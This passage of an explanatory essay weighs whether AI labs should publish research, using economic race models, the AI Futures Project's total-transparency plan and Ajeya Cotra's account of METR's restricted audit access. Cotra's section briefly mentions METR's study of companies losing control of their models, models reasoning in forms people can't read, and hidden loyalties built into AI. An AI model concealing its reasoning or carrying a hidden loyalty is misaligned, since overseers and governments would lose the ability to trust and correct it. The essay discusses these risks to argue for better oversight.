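The result changes if the risk is much lower. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the model's figure should be higher, but a lab's behavior depends on how much danger its managers see. At a given research share, the benefit of another month's delay is proportional to the cumulative hazard. By that rule, if the chance of catastrophe were about 4%, the labs' research share would stay at 50% even with full publication. Labs that saw almost no danger would put as much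 as they could into research either way, so publication would speed them up by reducing duplicated work.

### Late releases and foreign readers

Gan acknowledges that in practice labs don't publish everything immediately. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, which gives it a reason to hurry. With a six-month delay, like the embargo DeepMind reportedly applies to some papers, its chance of beating two evenly matched rivals to the prize would be 44% instead of 33%. A lab that keeps its best research private has a similar reason to hurry. If only one lab publishes, it helps its rivals and gets nothing in return, and those rivals can still win by being ahead.

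Partial openness could therefore combine the ways that openness and secrecy each speed progress. Rivals avoid duplicating some work, while the labs still profit from whatever they hold back. This seems to describe the present, when the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four months. The gap is short enough that followers benefit, but it still gives a leader time to earn a great deal.

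Gan's paper leaves out foreign rivals, who can also read published findings. The AI Futures Project puts China's lag in capability at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If US labs slowed down while publishing everything, China would probably need less than a year. Even a year adds little safety in Gan's model. The best common rule that delays arrival by no more than 12 months gives a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

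### Seeing a rival's progress without sharing its methods

Publication lets rivals use a lab's methods, but it also shows them how far the lab has gotten. Two economists, at MIT and Columbia University, have studied what happens when firms can see each other's progress but can't copy it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each develop at any speed from zero to one. A safety threshold rises at a steady speed g, which is less than one. Disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it ends both firms' profits. Before that, a firm earns

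e^(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α and β measure how much each matters.

The firms can avoid all risk by "pacing", or staying level with the threshold. Each is tempted to race ahead for higher profits, but its rival can threaten to race in return. Suppose the risk of disaster above the threshold is a constant λ. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the danger is too small to sustain permanent pacing. If λ is at least (1 − g)α, the danger alone is enough. Between those values, pacing depends on both the danger and the rival's threat.

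The threat is weaker if a firm can hide its progress. If rivals see a model only when the firm releases it, after a lag L, a cheating firm can race for that long before anyone responds. This gives it a lasting lead of L(1 − g), where g is the speed at which safety advances, as a fraction of full speed. If the lag is six months and g is one half, the lead equals three months of full-speed work.

In one of their illustrations, Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ and a discount rate of 3. With these values, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If λ is 0.75, pacing is possible under their formula only when the lag is at most 0.27 units of time. If λ is 0.9, the firms can tolerate a lag of up to 0.61, because racing is less attractive.

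The model supports a limited form of openness. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in the labs could report internal progress before an AI system's release. Rivals would learn how advanced the system was without learning how to build it. Transparency makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Even with a very short lag, it is still an equilibrium for both firms to race, because neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race.

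Faster news can make restraint harder. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by the same economists, assumes that a firm that stops can't start again and doesn't know whether its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop travels very slowly, racing can sustain itself indefinitely. When the firms trust each other moderately, somewhat faster news can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when news travels fast enough. A report that a rival is far ahead could also lead a lab to speed up, as in Ding's model of safety warnings.

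### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project wants much more openness than embedded evaluators would provide. On 9 July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the group's new proposal to slow AI development, force more transparency from labs and spread power across more companies and countries. *AI 2040* presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

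Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), summarizes the plan. The US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and companies train models only in audited clusters.

The plan also calls for "total research transparency". Anyone could see almost everything an AI researcher can see, including training code, model designs and experimental results, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay secret, even from the researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox that the alternative was AI projects hoarding their secrets for competitive reasons.

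This comes close to the full publication in Gan's model, but it doesn't rely on the labs' incentives alone. The two governments would also limit development directly, and China would have to open its research too. Both conditions address weaknesses in Gan's result.

#### Ajeya Cotra's assessment

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, and helped run its 2026 study of whether AI companies could lose control of their models. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026), published the day after the plan came out, compares the plan with her experience of the access companies allow now.

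METR had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a specific risk. It could ask whether a model did its reasoning in a form that people can't read, but it couldn't ask a company to "describe your training process in detail". Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact them. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence. Once they could talk to a wider group, their colleagues raised many points they hadn't considered.

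Cotra thinks total transparency would avoid these problems. Outside scientists could follow up on anything that looked strange, and competitors' researchers could point out when a company broke the rules. A company would also find it much harder to build a hidden loyalty into an AI that governments or armies depended on.

But she calls the proposal "a very tall order" because the companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the US would give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. Her experience is good evidence that current access is too narrow for outsiders to find unexpected risks. It is weaker evidence on whether publication would slow the labs, since her main argument is that outsiders could set and enforce better rules.

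#### A narrower proposal for the US

The AI Futures Project considers total transparency less desirable if only the US adopts it. For domestic regulation, it suggests that companies use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish.

Regulators can't easily tell safety research from capability research, and much work is both. Requiring companies to publish the results of any work they label as safety research would solve this problem. A company that did capability research under that label would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors could check whether the company had published the work instead of arguing about its purpose.

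The drawback is that companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make those experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with about 5% of computing power and allowing exceptions for code that reveals a model's design.

Publishing safety findings could also speed up the leading labs, and two models show how this can happen even as the danger falls. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept to their old speed. But racing labs would respond to the lower danger by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, which would shorten the period to about 17 months and bring the chance of catastrophe back up to 66%. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but firms that pace also advance faster,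 because they keep level with the threshold.

### The case against publishing capability research

The simplest argument against publishing capability research is that publication is permanent. If researchers later discover that a method is dangerous, anyone who has read the paper can still use it, including the unscrupulous developers Sutskever worried about in 2016.

In the *AI 2040* scenario, researchers come close to building an AI that keeps learning on the job from small amounts of data. Because all research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world notice quickly and begin to debate it. The method would be very valuable, but it would undermine the safety checks that developers carry out before release, since the model could pick up new abilities afterward. The debate might produce a sensible ban, but a secret AI project could ignore the ban and benefit greatly from using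 the method.

Even if publication removed every open lab's reason to race, a secret project could gain an advantage by reading the others' findings, withholding its own and skipping the safety work. In Gan's terms, it would still be in a contest, and the labs that slowed down would be helping it get ahead. Publication is therefore much safer if someone can detect and stop the developers who don't take part.

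Chips are the obvious thing to monitor because training the largest models takes huge data centers. If a careless developer has the ideas but not the chips, publishing more ideas does limited harm. But a published discovery might make training so efficient that a small, easily hidden cluster would be enough. Inspectors who counted only large data centers would then miss the most dangerous projects. Restricting what researchers may tell one another would reduce that risk, but it would also keep evidence from outside safety researchers.

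Secrecy does less to protect a lab's lead if rivals can steal its findings. The AI Futures Project says that US companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government, and that the case for unilateral transparency depends partly on whether Chinese companies would steal the algorithms anyway. If they would, secrecy mainly keeps the findings from the public, academics and less capable competitors. Better security would make secrecy more effective, so a lab would give up more of its advantage by publishing.

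The arguments against publication are strongest for new training methods that a less careful developer could use immediately. They are weaker for test results, accident reports and estimates of an unreleased model's capabilities, which help outsiders judge the danger without revealing how to build the system.
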